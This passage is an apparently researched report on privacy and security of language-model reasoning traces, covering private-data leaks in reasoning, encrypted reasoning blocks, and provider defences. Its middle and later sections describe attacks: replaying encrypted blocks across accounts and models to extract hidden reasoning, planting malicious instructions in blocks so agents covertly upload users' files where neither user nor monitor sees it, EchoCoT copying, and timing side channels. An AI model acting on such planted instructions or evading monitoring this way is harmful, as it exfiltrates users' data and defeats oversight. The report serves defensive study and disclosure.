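Qiao and colleagues found the same trade-off without forcing the length of the reasoning. Turning reasoning on lowered the rate at which the four models' answers leaked from 89.4% to 81.4%. But when leaks in the trace were also counted, the rate with reasoning on was 92.4%, slightly higher than without reasoning. In Otroshi Shahreza's tests, reasoning lowered the leak rate in Qwen3 8B's answers from 55% to 42% and raised it in Apertus 8B's from 69% to 79%, while total exposure rose for both models.

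In *Safer Reasoning Traces*, Ahrend, Eder and colleagues (2026) report a much larger effect, with step-by-step reasoning increasing disclosure. They put a synthetic personal detail, such as a phone number, in the prompt and asked the model for it, 100 times for each of 11 kinds of detail. Six models repeated the detail in 52.3% of trials when asked plainly and in 86.3% when asked to think step by step. For Llama 3.3, the rate for social security numbers rose from 4% to 100%.

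These numbers are weak evidence about the effect of reasoning itself. The step-by-step prompt also asked the model to recall the earlier conversation and fill in a form with a field for the final answer, and either could have made it more likely to comply. The details were presented as the user's own, so many of these "leaks" only repeated what the user had just said. In a separate test with different limits on reasoning length, most models leaked considerably more once they were allowed any reasoning, then levelled off. OpenAI's o3 was the exception. Its leak rate rose gradually to 53%, though the limits often cut its replies short.

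Whether reasoning makes a model more discreet depends on what researchers count as a leak. Otroshi Shahreza asked models for another person's record directly, and also for facts they could compute from it, such as the age gap between that person and the user. To rule out lucky guesses, each question about a computed fact came in two versions with different correct answers, and a model had to get both right. With reasoning, Qwen3 8B was less likely to reveal the record when asked directly, and its answers contained fewer names and numbers to flag. But it answered both versions correctly for 75% of pairs, compared with 19% without reasoning.

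A refusal can also reveal private information. When a user asked whether someone had a mental-health diagnosis, Qwen3 32B with reasoning refused for 75% of the people who had one and 25% of those who didn't. For most of the remaining people without a diagnosis, it simply answered "no". The model looked up the diagnosis before deciding whether to refuse, so anyone who knew the pattern could treat a refusal as evidence of a diagnosis.

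### Instructions and filters

The easiest remedy is to tell the model to keep private data out of its reasoning, but this hardly works. Otroshi Shahreza found that such an instruction did not significantly reduce reasoning-only leaks in any of the seven models tested. In Olmo 3 7B, they rose from 13% to 17%. Similarly, the models in *Leaky Thoughts* ignored the placeholders. Models are trained heavily to follow instructions in their answers, but probably much less to follow them in their reasoning.

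Instructions about the answer work somewhat better. Qiao and colleagues tried three, such as telling the model to include only what the task required. With reasoning off, the best instruction lowered the leak rate by less than 3 points. With reasoning on, the best lowered it from 81.4% to 69.8%, though the model completed slightly fewer tasks. So reasoning seems to help a model apply a privacy rule to its public answers. With reasoning off, additional training on safe answers lowered Qwen3-32B's leak rate from 78.4% to 64.8% on a separate set of tasks.

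Software can also edit the reasoning before the model answers. Green and colleagues paused each model after its reasoning, had another model replace the private details with placeholders, and then let the original model answer. The edits made the answers only about 3 points more private on average, while the share of appropriate details that the models provided fell by 8 points. Two models' answers became no more private, because those models took the details from the prompt instead of relying on the edited reasoning.

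Ahrend and colleagues compared five filters that check the model's output for personal details. They measured each filter's recall, which is the share of leaks it caught, and gave it a risk-weighted score from 0 to 1. The score also penalises false alarms and gives a credit card number nine times the weight of a name.

| Filter | Recall | Risk-weighted score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed patterns, such as the @ in an email address | 41% | 0.63 |
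| Simple classifier based on word counts | 32% | 0.31 |
| GLiNER2, a small model that finds names, numbers and similar items | 56% | 0.84 |
| o4-mini as a judge | 49% | 0.68 |
| Claude Opus as a judge | 85% | 0.74 |

Claude Opus caught the most leaks overall, but GLiNER2 did better on the most sensitive details. No filter was reliable on every model. Opus scored above 0.99 on Llama 3.3 and Mixtral but only 0.26 on DeepSeek-R1, where the fixed patterns did best with 0.64. The researchers suspect that DeepSeek-R1's long reasoning rephrases the details, making them harder to detect. They did not test the filters against deliberate attempts to evade them. A filter that looks for identifiers would also miss the age gaps and refusals in Otroshi Shahreza's study, since a bare "yes" contains no identifier.

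Deleting old reasoning from the conversation removes one way it can reach a later answer. To test this, Otroshi Shahreza left the earlier reasoning in the history, removed the other person's record from the prompt, and asked the model what it had found. Olmo 3 7B repeated part of the record in 8 of 57 conversations and Apertus 8B in 2 of 22, while the other models almost never did. OpenAI's library for Harmony deletes old reasoning only when the last assistant message is a final answer, so in a longer conversation it can miss reasoning that the developer's software has sent back from earlier turns. To cover that case, vLLM finds the most recent final answer and drops all analysis messages before it.

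## Encrypted reasoning returned to the client

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google encrypt their closed models' reasoning, send it to the customer's software with the model's reply, and expect it back unchanged with the next request. Customers therefore often have to store reasoning that they can't read, whereas developers who run gpt-oss can read the model's old reasoning and have to decide how much of it to keep.

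In 2026 a cryptographer and then a larger team of researchers tested this arrangement and found that they could expose the contents of encrypted reasoning blocks without breaking the encryption. This was possible because providers accepted the blocks in the wrong conversation, from the wrong account and often on the wrong model.

### Why the customer stores it

Developers send requests to a closed model through an API, an interface that lets one program use another. Many of these APIs can work statelessly, meaning the provider's server keeps nothing about the conversation between requests, so the customer's software sends the whole conversation each time. The software has all the messages but not the hidden reasoning, which the model needs if it has stopped mid-task to call a tool.

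The provider could store the model's reasoning. By default, OpenAI keeps each response from its main API for at least 30 days, and a developer can continue the conversation by sending the ID of the last response. But some customers don't want the provider to store anything. OpenAI promises eligible customers that it won't retain their prompts or the model's responses once it has processed a request (*Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*, 2026). Reasoning often repeats parts of the prompt, so storing it would break that promise. For these customers, OpenAI turns storage off, even if the developer requests it, and returns the reasoning in encrypted form.

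Storage also costs money, which is the reason Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) emphasise in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, the larger of the two investigations.

### One block through two tool calls

Google's *Thought signatures* gives an example in which a user asks Gemini to check flight AA100 and, if it is delayed, book a taxi for two hours before departure. The model reasons about the request and decides to look up the flight. Its reply contains a call to the flight tool and, attached to the call, an encrypted block that Google calls a thought signature.

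The customer's software runs the tool, and the result shows that the flight is delayed until noon. The software sends a second request containing the user's question, the tool call, the block and the result. Google's server decrypts the block so that the model can use its earlier reasoning again, and the model calls the taxi tool for 10 a.m. This call comes with a second block. The software books the taxi and sends a third request with everything so far, including both blocks, and the model answers in ordinary text.

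On Gemini 3 models, the server returns an error if either block is missing. Google's *Thought signatures* guide for Cloud customers compares a block to a "save state" that lets the model resume its reasoning. Developers can skip the check for tool calls that Gemini didn't make, such as those in a conversation imported from another company's model. So the check seems meant mainly to maintain answer quality, and it doesn't prove that the model made every call in its history.

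Anthropic and OpenAI also return encrypted reasoning to the client. A Claude thinking block has a field for a readable summary, which is often empty, and a `signature` field with an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. Anthropic rebuilds the reasoning from the encrypted copy, so any text a customer adds to an empty summary field has no effect. OpenAI's field for the encrypted copy is `encrypted_content`.

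Models now use these blocks for longer. By default, OpenAI's models before GPT-5.6 ignored reasoning from earlier turns, but GPT-5.6 models use any that is available. Most recent Claude models also keep earlier reasoning for the whole conversation. A long agent session can therefore build up dozens of blocks.

### What the encryption guarantees

The blocks appear to use authenticated encryption with associated data, or AEAD. No provider had published the details of its scheme by July 2026, so outsiders have inferred this from the format of the blocks and the errors they cause. In general, AEAD works like this:

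```
Encrypt(K, N, A, P)     ->  C, T
Decrypt(K, N, A, C, T)  ->  P, or "reject"
```

| Symbol | Name | What it is here |
| --- | --- | --- |
| P | Plaintext | The model's reasoning |
| K | Key | A secret that only the provider has |
| N | Nonce | A number used only once with each key, so that the same text encrypts differently each time |
| A | Associated data | Context that the tag covers but that stays unencrypted |
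| C | Ciphertext | The encrypted reasoning |
| T | Tag | A short code calculated from the key, the nonce, the associated data and the ciphertext |

If anyone has changed the ciphertext, the nonce or the associated data, the server computes a different tag and rejects the block. Customers can't read the reasoning either, because they don't have the key.

The server can fill in the associated data from what it already has about the current request, such as which account sent it, instead of reading it from the block. Suppose account 17 receives a block whose associated data is "account 17", and account 52 later sends that block. The server fills in "account 52", computes a different tag and rejects the block. If the associated data had been only a version number, the tags would have matched for both accounts.

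Even in that second case, the server can verify that the provider made the block, which SS7 could not do for commands. But nothing in the block shows where it belongs.

Legitimate software sends the same block many times, so the server can't reject repeats as a bank can with payment orders. In the flight example, the first block went back to Google with the second request and again with the third. The server instead has to recognise when a block is sent in the wrong context.

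### Replays across conversations and accounts

In May 2026 the cryptographer Matthew Green (not the Green of *Leaky Thoughts*) published *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* on Cryptography Engineering, describing a weekend of experiments. An error message about a signature in one of Claude's thinking blocks had made him wonder why the blocks were signed. Whenever he altered the encrypted part of a block, he got an error, but an unaltered block worked again later in the same conversation, in a different conversation, and even on a different account. OpenAI also accepted blocks on models other than the one that had produced them, while the Claude models were more restrictive.

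Even if the server accepts a block, the model may not use it, and most of the replays had no visible effect. In one case, however, a session reasoned about a social security number, and when Matthew Green replayed the block on another account, GPT-5.5 produced the same number without being asked. He didn't manage to extract real secrets. When he told the first session not to show the data to the user, the model mostly followed that instruction even after he had moved the block.

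He concluded that each company was probably using a single key for everyone's reasoning. If each account had its own key, the server couldn't have decrypted a block from another account. With a single key, one secret protects the reasoning of every Zero Data Retention customer.

It also makes the nonces more important. Anthropic's blocks seem to contain 12-byte nonces, which he thought were probably a bit too short. If a provider picks such nonces at random, the chance of a repeat among n blocks under the same key is roughly n²/2⁹⁷. That is about 1 in 160,000 for a trillion blocks, but 6% for a hundred trillion. In the encryption schemes that usually use nonces this long, a repeat can reveal information about both texts and help an attacker forge tags. Outsiders don't know how Anthropic chooses its nonces or how often it changes its keys, so this may not be a problem in practice.

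Matthew Green's cross-account result is hard to reconcile with an earlier report about OpenAI. Kankute, Dholakia and Jaff (2026) work on LiteLLM, software that can spread requests over several accounts. In February they reported that OpenAI had rejected blocks because the organisation ID inside didn't match the sender's. Perhaps Green's two accounts belonged to the same organisation, or perhaps OpenAI checked only some requests. The second seems more likely, because Panfilov and colleagues later succeeded with OpenAI blocks from strangers' sessions. A company can use a single key and still check accounts by decrypting each block and comparing the ID inside with the sender's.

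Matthew Green reported his findings to OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI said it couldn't reproduce them, and Green sent his scripts too late. Anthropic saw no security implications in replays, but said it might warn developers in its documentation. Green considered that reasonable, but still wanted both companies to stop replays across sessions and accounts. He recommended "patching holes before you see the water coming through them". He also reported that the length of an encrypted block and the time a model takes can reveal secrets, which better encryption wouldn't fix.

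### Replays across models

Panfilov and colleagues ran their tests in early July, less than two months later. Each Claude model they tested accepted blocks from all the others, except that blocks from Claude Fable 5 worked only on Fable 5. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models accepted each other's blocks and those of earlier models, while GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini accepted only their own. All the Gemini models accepted one another's blocks.

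This mattered because companies train their best models hardest to keep their reasoning secret, while their cheaper models often have weaker safeguards. The team gave a stronger model's block to a weaker model from the same company and got it to write out the contents. The stronger model's refusals therefore didn't protect its reasoning when a less guarded model could read the block.

Only the companies have the original reasoning, so the researchers could not compare the recovered text with it directly. Instead, they used 120 programming problems and compared the length of each recovered trace with the number of reasoning tokens billed. The two were close for most problems. A model could invent text of the right length, but the recovered traces also contained API keys and personal details that the weaker model had no other way to get. The recovered text was therefore probably mostly accurate,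 if not word for word.

The companies worry mainly about distillation, which means training one model on another's output. Panfilov and colleagues estimated that recovering 10,000 reasoning traces of 12,000 tokens each would cost about $720. They also looked for signs that another company might already have trained on such reasoning. On 30 exam questions, they gave the open model Kimi-K3 the first 1% of Claude Opus 4.8's reasoning and let it write the rest. On 29 of them, its answers shared more wording with Opus's than they did without this start. Inkling, another open model, hardly changed. The researchers stress that this doesn't establish that anyone trained Kimi-K3 on Claude's reasoning.

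The recovered reasoning could also contain material the model had properly kept out of its answer. In one example, Opus 4.8 gave carmakers harmless advice on preventing theft, but its reasoning covered the weaknesses thieves exploit.

### Private data in public sessions

People often publish logs of their sessions with AI agents, for example so that others can reproduce their research. Panfilov and colleagues collected 6,708 such sessions from GitHub and Hugging Face and recovered the reasoning from 315,320 encrypted blocks. They found 367 items of personal data and 182 credentials, such as passwords and API keys. This sensitive information appeared in 0.3% of the blocks, spread across 328 sessions (4.9%).

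The totals include benchmark sessions, in which much of the personal data belonged to invented people. Sessions from real users accounted for 62 API keys, 33 passwords, 24 access tokens and 7 private keys. A language model did the labelling, so the counts probably contain some mistakes.

Most of this information also appeared in the visible conversation. On a broader count of sensitive items, the researchers found 704 in the reasoning from real users' sessions, and 640 of those could also be read in the visible text of the logs. The other 64 are more worrying, because a careful user might have removed them from the visible text and considered the log safe. Some might also have come from the model's memory of earlier conversations, in which case the user may never have typed them in that session.

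When a user asked the agent to anonymise a session, it reread the history and listed the values it had to remove. This could make things worse, because the list was in the agent's hidden reasoning, where the user couldn't inspect or edit it. The only safe option was to delete the encrypted reasoning blocks before publishing the session.

### Instructions hidden in a block

Replays also threaten integrity. An attacker can get a model to reason about a malicious instruction, keep the encrypted block, and add it to a session that other people might continue. Anyone who resumes that session sends the block to the provider as the model's own earlier reasoning. The instruction doesn't appear in the visible text, so neither the user nor a program monitoring the conversation can spot it.

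Panfilov and colleagues demonstrated this in two tests. In the first, they moved a block from o4-mini to GPT-5.6 Sol and asked for a script to add a closing slide to a presentation. The script added the slide and also uploaded the presentation to the attacker's server. In the second, they planted a block near the end of a long research session. When Claude Opus 4.7 continued the session, it kept a file of notes on its methods and uploaded the file after every change.

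The researchers report two demonstrations but no success rate. Unlike Ye and colleagues' forgeries, the planted reasoning didn't have to imitate anything, because a model had really written it and the tag was valid. Neither fact shows that the reasoning belonged to the conversation where it was planted.

### Binding blocks to their context

The researchers reported the attacks to the providers before publishing. All the providers acknowledged the report, and afterwards the team could no longer carry out the same attacks, though variations might still work.

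The paper also proposes several remedies. In the table, compaction means replacing old messages with a summary so that a long conversation still fits in the model's input.

| Remedy | Replays it rejects | Model switching | History compaction | Server storage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bind to the account | From another account | No effect | No effect | None |
| Bind to a conversation ID | From another conversation, if the server can verify the ID | No effect | No effect | Possibly a record of IDs |
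| Bind to the model | On any model the rule excludes | Loses reasoning on excluded switches | No effect | None |
| Bind to the message history | After any change to earlier messages | No effect if the history stays the same | Rewriting old messages invalidates later blocks | None |
| Keep reasoning on the server | Any that the server checks for | The provider decides | The provider can do it | All the reasoning |
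| Retire old keys | Of any block made with those keys | Old conversations lose their reasoning | Same | A list of retired keys |
| Delete reasoning after each turn | Of anything from earlier turns | Nothing to carry over | Nothing to preserve | None, or a brief copy during tool calls |

Binding to the account is the easiest because the server already checks who is sending a request, so it only has to include the account in the associated data. But this causes problems for people who change accounts. In the forum thread *Codex App*, a user of OpenAI's coding agent reached a usage limit, switched from a ChatGPT login to an API key, and could no longer continue the same session. Starting a new session and pasting in the old text lost too much.

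A conversation ID gives limited protection in a stateless API. If the customer's software supplies the ID, an attacker can copy it along with the block. The message history is harder to fake. The server can calculate a hash, a short fingerprint, of everything before the block and use it as the associated data. If someone changes one word of an earlier message, the tag no longer matches. The provider doesn't need to store anything, because the customer already sends the whole history.

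Panfilov and colleagues thought this would be too strict. Customers have good reasons to compact a conversation, to branch it, or to move it to a cheaper model halfway through. In an appendix, they propose a chain in which each block depends on the one before it. The paper uses the same symbol for the reasoning and the associated data. With r for the reasoning and a for the hash that goes into the associated data, the formula is:

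aₙ₊₁ = H(user ID ∥ session ID ∥ H(rₙ ∥ salt₂) ∥ salt₁)

H is the hash function, ∥ joins pieces of data end to end, and the salts are extra values mixed in. One stolen block is no longer enough, because an attacker who uses the fifth block must also send the fourth, which requires the third, and so on. The researchers accept that someone could still replay a complete conversation in its original order. Taken literally, the formula also seems to cover the reasoning but not the messages in between, so an altered tool result would pass.

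The appendix distinguishes between proving that one block came before another and proving that nothing is missing between them. Compaction breaks only the second proof, because removing a block changes every hash after it. As a compromise, the appendix proposes a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs until only one, the root, is left. The provider would keep the root and use it to check any stretch of the conversation that remains. This takes very little storage, but the API would no longer be stateless.

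Another of the paper's goals is that a server should never accept the same block twice. This can't work in an API where customers are supposed to resend every earlier block with each request.

### What providers check now

In June 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models* guide listed no rules about replays. By November, OpenAI was removing reasoning when a customer switched to another organisation, another model family or a less capable model in the same family. Moving to a more capable model in the family was still allowed. From GPT-6.2 on, OpenAI also removes reasoning if someone has inserted or edited anything before it. Deleting whole messages doesn't trigger removal, so the check is closer to the paper's weaker kind of ordering than to a hash of the full history.

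GPT-6.2 also checks an identifier for the end user. This check can keep one user of an app from using another's reasoning, but it can't stop a dishonest developer, because the developer's software supplies the identifier. If any of these checks fails, the model answers without the reasoning, and the response includes the cause of the failure.

Anthropic's support article *Preserved thinking* explains that people had been editing the conversation before a reasoning block to get Claude to print its reasoning, sometimes using thousands of fake accounts. The API now checks that the system prompt, tools and earlier messages are the same as when Claude produced the block. If they aren't, the request fails, unless the developer has chosen to have the affected blocks dropped. The check applies to all API users of Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. On Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it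 applies only to accounts created since 31 August 2026.

Anthropic also ties each block from four of its newest models (Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5) to the account that created it or a linked one. One reason it gives is the privacy of shared transcripts, a change from its reply to Matthew Green in May. The other is to stop distillers from moving their transcripts to a new account after a ban.

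When a customer switches between recent models, reasoning generally carries over only to a more capable model. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, *Preserved thinking*, Opus 5.5 can't read reasoning blocks from the more capable Fable 5.1. The API leaves those blocks out while the customer is using Opus, and Fable can use them again if the customer switches back.

Anthropic states that every Claude model can still read blocks from Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5, Haiku 4.5 and earlier models in those lines, and its account rule doesn't cover these older blocks. The published attack on Opus 4.8 stopped working anyway, so Anthropic probably blocks it another way. Anthropic mentions classifiers that detect distillation, and its newer models may refuse requests for their reasoning. These defences can miss an attempt that a tag check would have stopped.

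The rules in Google's guide cover where a signature has to go, but not whose account it came from. In an undated post about Google's Interactions API, Schmid wrote that developers could switch models mid-session, pass along the old blocks and let the server handle the rest. Google presumably changed something after the disclosure, since the attack stopped working on Gemini too, but it is less clear what.

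Anthropic thinks compaction by the customer's own software is the most common reason developers have to change their code for the stricter checks, and it offers to do the compaction on its servers instead. Dropping the thinking blocks also works, but the model may then write many more tokens, probably because it has to redo some of its reasoning. Removing a secret from the history can have a similar effect, because Anthropic tells developers to remove every later thinking block as well.

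### Storage, revocation and deletion

If the provider stores the reasoning, the customer needs only a random identifier for it. But if the server accepted an identifier from any account and in any conversation, people could replay identifiers as they did blocks. The provider would still have to check the context, though this is easier when it has the original conversation on file. Panfilov and colleagues therefore go too far in writing that storing the reasoning would rule out replay and extraction altogether because the customer no longer has a block to copy.

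Storage has disadvantages for customers too, because it conflicts with Zero Data Retention and the reasoning disappears when the storage period ends. In *Unable to fetch encrypted content with stored responses*, a developer complained that OpenAI wouldn't supply encrypted copies of stored reasoning, which made it impossible to move a conversation to another project with its reasoning intact or to resume it after 30 days.

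None of the new bindings protects blocks that people have already published, because those blocks contain no record of the context they belong to. Panfilov and colleagues recommend retiring the old keys and refusing anything encrypted with them. They also suggest a transition period in which verified owners could exchange old blocks for new ones, because honest customers would otherwise lose the reasoning in their old sessions. However, old blocks can still be replayed while the provider accepts both kinds.

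Providers could also revoke individual blocks after noticing suspicious use. Anthropic has a somewhat similar rule for accounts. On its newer models, it may ignore a block from another account if that account is no longer in good standing. This helps against a distiller whom Anthropic has banned, but it doesn't protect an ordinary user who has published a log by mistake, because that user's account is still in good standing.

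The simplest remedy is to delete the reasoning after each turn and never give it to the customer, so that published logs contain no reasoning to steal. But a turn can include many tool calls, as in the flight example, and the model needs its reasoning until the last one is finished. The provider would have to store the reasoning until then, send it out as a block, or have the model restart its reasoning after every call. Newer models from Anthropic and OpenAI instead keep reasoning from earlier turns by default. Unless the companies reverse this, customers' computers will hold more encrypted reasoning, and the checks on where it can be used will matter more.

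## What encryption of reasoning cannot hide

Even if a provider ties every encrypted block of reasoning to the right account and conversation, its server still has to decrypt the block before the model can use it. The model then receives its earlier reasoning as plain text, so anyone who can get the model to repeat that text can read it without breaking the encryption.

Panfilov and colleagues therefore consider encrypted reasoning "semi-hidden" at best. Providers have stopped the group's replay attacks, but this limit would remain under any encryption scheme, because a model must be able to read its reasoning to use it. The group advises users never to rely on encrypted reasoning blocks to keep anything confidential.

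### Copying reasoning between tool calls

A model has to keep its reasoning while it waits for a tool, as in the flight example. *EchoCoT* (Qu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker with ordinary API access can use this period to get the model to copy its reasoning, often nearly word for word, into text the customer can read.

A model can easily write something that merely resembles its reasoning, so the researchers used a strict measure of success. It starts with the length of the copy:

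length error = | tokens in the copy ÷ tokens in the original − 1 |

A copy counted as a success if its length was within 10% of the original's and at least 90% of the original's tokens appeared in exactly matching stretches. The researchers could check this on three models whose reasoning is readable. They tuned the attack on one collection of questions, then tested it on 360 other questions from that collection and 100 from each of three datasets not used for tuning.

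| Model | Same collection | MATH500 (mathematics) | JEEBench (science and mathematics) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 66.4% | 80% | 71% | 64% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 30.8% | 19% | 12% | 37% |
| GLM-5.2 | 41.9% | 50% | 50% | 40% |

In one case DeepSeek reproduced a 21,106-token trace with differences in only three of 1,132 lines, all in mathematical notation. DeepSeek's success rate fell to 32% for traces longer than 16,000 tokens. When the attack failed, the copy was usually too short, but none of the short copies were refusals, so these models don't seem to have been resisting the attack.

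Asking a model for its reasoning one turn later never worked, probably because the services had already dropped it. Newer closed models keep their reasoning for the whole conversation, which might give an attacker more time to extract it.

For closed models, the evidence is indirect because only the provider has the original reasoning. Qu and colleagues tested three Gemini and two Claude models on 400 questions. In place of the original, they compared each copy of the reasoning with the reported number of reasoning tokens and the provider's summary. The copy's length was within 10% of the reported count on 9.5% of questions for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the lowest rate, and 36.5% for Gemini 2.5, the highest. Among copies within 30% of the reported count that also had a summary to compare, the copy supported 85% to 99% of the summary's claims on average.

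Neither sign is conclusive. The researchers made up to three copies per question and kept the one closest in length, so a close match is less surprising. Any competent solution to the same problem would also contain much of what the summary mentions. But length was a fairly good guide on the readable models, where the published failure counts imply that about 3% of DeepSeek's copies of the right length and about 22% of Qwen's were rewordings. Some of the closed-model copies are therefore probably close to the real reasoning, but there is no way to tell how many.

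*Capable yet Parsimonious* (Luo, Ren and colleagues, 2026) also found that closed models can write reasoning-like text in other output fields when their reasoning mode is off.

### Defences against copying

Qu and colleagues tried several defences on 100 questions. The table gives the average success rate across the three readable models. For the last column, they retuned the attack with the defence in place.

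| Defence | Original attack | Retuned attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 46.0% | Not applicable |
| Delete the reasoning after the first tool call | 0% | Not tested |
| Instruct the model not to reveal its reasoning | 5.0% | 9.7% |
| Hide the number of reasoning tokens | 14.7% | 30.3% |
| Hide all token counts | 12.0% to 15.0% | Not tested |
| Report a count that is wrong by 20% to 30% | 13.0% | Not tested |

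Deleting the reasoning stops the attack completely, but the model needs that reasoning to finish the task. Of the practical defences, the instruction worked best on average, but its effect varied widely between models. The retuned attack never succeeded on Qwen or GLM but succeeded 29% of the time on DeepSeek. The attacker in these tests is the API customer, who normally writes the system prompt, so the provider would have to add the instruction itself.

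An attacker can use token counts to judge how complete a copy of the reasoning is. If the provider hides only the reasoning count, the attacker can estimate it by subtracting the visible text's count from the total. When every count was hidden, more than one in ten attacks still succeeded. Another test used false counts, but the attacker didn't know they were false, so the result may overstate how well false counts protect the reasoning.

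Anthropic uses classifiers that can decline a request. Its *Refusals and fallback* lists a category, `reasoning_extraction`, for requests that ask the model to reproduce its internal reasoning in its response. The category applies to six recent models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5. Qu and colleagues tested two older Claude models that are not among the six, so their results don't show how well the classifiers work.

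Developers can trigger this refusal by accident. Many ask a model to fill in a "reasoning" field before its answer or keep a running log of its thoughts, and the wording may be in a tool description they have forgotten. The API can retry some other kinds of refused requests on a different Claude model, but Anthropic recommends no alternative model for this kind and tells developers to change the prompt. It also charges for these refusals even when the model produced nothing, because it wants to discourage large-scale attempts and measures few false positives in this category.

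Developers can still ask for a short explanation, the evidence for a result or a summary of what the model did. A detailed explanation differs from the reasoning itself only in degree, so some honest requests will probably always come close to asking for the reasoning.

### What length and time reveal

A model that never repeats a word of its reasoning still reveals roughly how much it wrote. Modern encryption generally preserves length, apart from a small fixed addition:

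size of encrypted text = size of original text + constant

Matthew Green's post on Cryptography Engineering describes a small experiment in which the amount of encrypted reasoning leaked a secret. He gave a model the secret and told it never to disclose it. He set a task that needed little reasoning if one bit of the secret was 0 and a lot if it was 1, with the same visible reply in both cases. The model followed its instructions, but the size of the encrypted block, the number of reasoning tokens and the response time all depended on the bit. He ran 80 trials, ten for each bit of an eight-bit secret, and the short and long responses were easy to tell apart. Response time may be the most useful signal to an attacker, because users of an ordinary chat product can measure it without seeing encrypted blocks or token counts.

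Green called his test absurd, and he had planted the secret himself. He also hoped to recover the companies' own system prompts, but concluded that the models had none when used through the API. The experiment shows that the leak exists, but not that anyone could do much harm with it.

Better encryption can't prevent this, because the model does more work in one case than in the other. Green's best suggestion was to decide whether a request is acceptable before the model reasons about it, but he noted that this decision often requires reasoning too.

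Secrets can also affect a model's replies when the task isn't designed to expose them. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) tested whether a secret number in a model's context influenced its responses. Even with all digits removed, the responses' length, style or meaning gave statistically significant information about the number in all six models. Length revealed the most for GPT-5.4 and meaning for Claude Opus, so a single fix is unlikely to work for every model.

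### Padding and coarser reporting

A provider can reduce leaks through block size by padding blocks with meaningless data before encryption. If it rounds every block up to one of seven sizes, doubling from 512 to 32,768 tokens, a block's size reveals at most log₂ 7, or about 2.8, bits. Padding then at most doubles the length of any block longer than 512 tokens. This hides small differences well, but Green's attack needs only one bit, and an attacker can choose tasks whose blocks differ enough in length to be padded to different sizes.

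Padding every encrypted block to the largest size would hide the length of the reasoning. But a 300-token trace would become more than 100 times longer, and customers who keep dozens of blocks in a conversation would have to store the padded blocks and send them back with each request.

Response time is harder to hide. *Mirage* (2026) proves that an attacker can do no better than guess when response times are exactly equal, though it studies a different timing leak, in the memory that servers reuse between requests. To make response times equal for reasoning, a provider would have to delay every easy reply until a hard one would have finished. Few users would wait minutes for a simple answer, so a provider could probably only partly hide the differences.

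In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) trained classifiers to recognise encrypted conversations about money laundering from only the size and timing of the data packets. They estimated that, if one conversation in 10,000 was on this topic, someone watching network traffic could identify 5% to 20% of the conversations about it without false alarms on 17 of 28 models. Random padding, sending several tokens together and adding dummy packets each made the attack less effective, but none stopped it. Padding by the model's provider may also not protect people who use the model through another application. *NetEcho* (2025) found that an application built on a padded service could still send its own users one token at a time, which exposed the pattern again.

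Providers could also round or hide token counts, but customers pay by the token, so this would make their bills harder to check. Anthropic already charges for the full reasoning rather than the summary developers see, so the billed token count doesn't match the visible text.

*CoIn* (2025) proposed a way for a trusted auditor to verify the number of reasoning tokens without reading the reasoning. The provider would commit to its data in advance and reveal numerical representations of selected tokens. *Token Inflation* (2026) showed that a dishonest provider could defeat this by reusing or inventing plausible reasoning, inflating the count by an average of 1,469% without being detected. Another audit method allowed inflation of about 51% even when the auditor could see all the reasoning. Exact counts therefore don't guarantee an honest bill, but without them customers would have even less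 information to check it.

### Rebuilding reasoning from answers

A competitor may not need the original reasoning. In *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026) describe trace inversion, which trains a model to write a plausible reasoning trace from a question, an answer and, where available, a summary. Their inversion model learned from DeepSeek-R1, an open model whose reasoning is public. They bought 10,000 responses from GPT-5.4 mini for about $173, used the inversion model to write traces for them, and trained a small student model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on the results.

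The student scored 76.0% on MATH500, a mathematics benchmark, compared with 68.4% after training on GPT-5.4 mini's answers alone. This gap overstates the method's benefit, because training on the answers alone had made the student worse.

| What the student learned from | MATH500 | JEEBench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No extra training | 71.2% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers | 68.4% | 27.6% |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers and summaries | 19.8% | 1.6% |
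| DeepSeek-R1's own reasoning and answers | 72.2% | 43.7% |
| Reconstructed reasoning, made without summaries | 71.8% | 41.6% |
| Reconstructed reasoning, made with summaries | 76.0% | 43.7% |

Training on the reconstructions raised the MATH500 score by 4.8 points compared with no extra training and by 3.8 points compared with training on R1's freely available reasoning. On JEEBench, it gave no gain over R1's reasoning. A second student, Llama-3.1-8B, did better with R1's reasoning on both benchmarks. R1 is about as capable as GPT-5.4 mini, so stealing GPT-5.4 mini's reasoning could add little to what the researchers already had.

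The method helped more when the reconstruction model was trained on a much weaker open model. The Qwen student then reached 31.6% on JEEBench, compared with 19.7% from the weak model's own reasoning. This setup is closer to the situation of a company trying to catch up with a leading laboratory.

Reconstructed reasoning can be useful without being accurate. Zhang and colleagues tested the method on R1, where they could compare the result with the real trace, and found a token overlap of only about 53% when they started from the weak model. *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation* (2026), which works from final answers alone, cautions that a better student model doesn't prove that anyone has recovered the original reasoning.

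Hiding reasoning doesn't prevent capability theft, as Zhang and colleagues conclude, but it does seem to make copying harder. In their test on R1, the Qwen student scored 43.7% on JEEBench after training on the real traces and 36.3% after training on reconstructions based on the weak model. Summaries helped the reconstruction, so a provider that mainly wants to prevent copying has some reason to leave them out.

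### Whether providers should hide reasoning

The case for hiding a model's reasoning is partly commercial. In February 2026 Anthropic accused several competitors of collecting large amounts of Claude's output to train their own models. There is also a safety argument, which Panfilov and colleagues accept, that hidden reasoning lets a model consider harmful information before answering without passing it on to the user.

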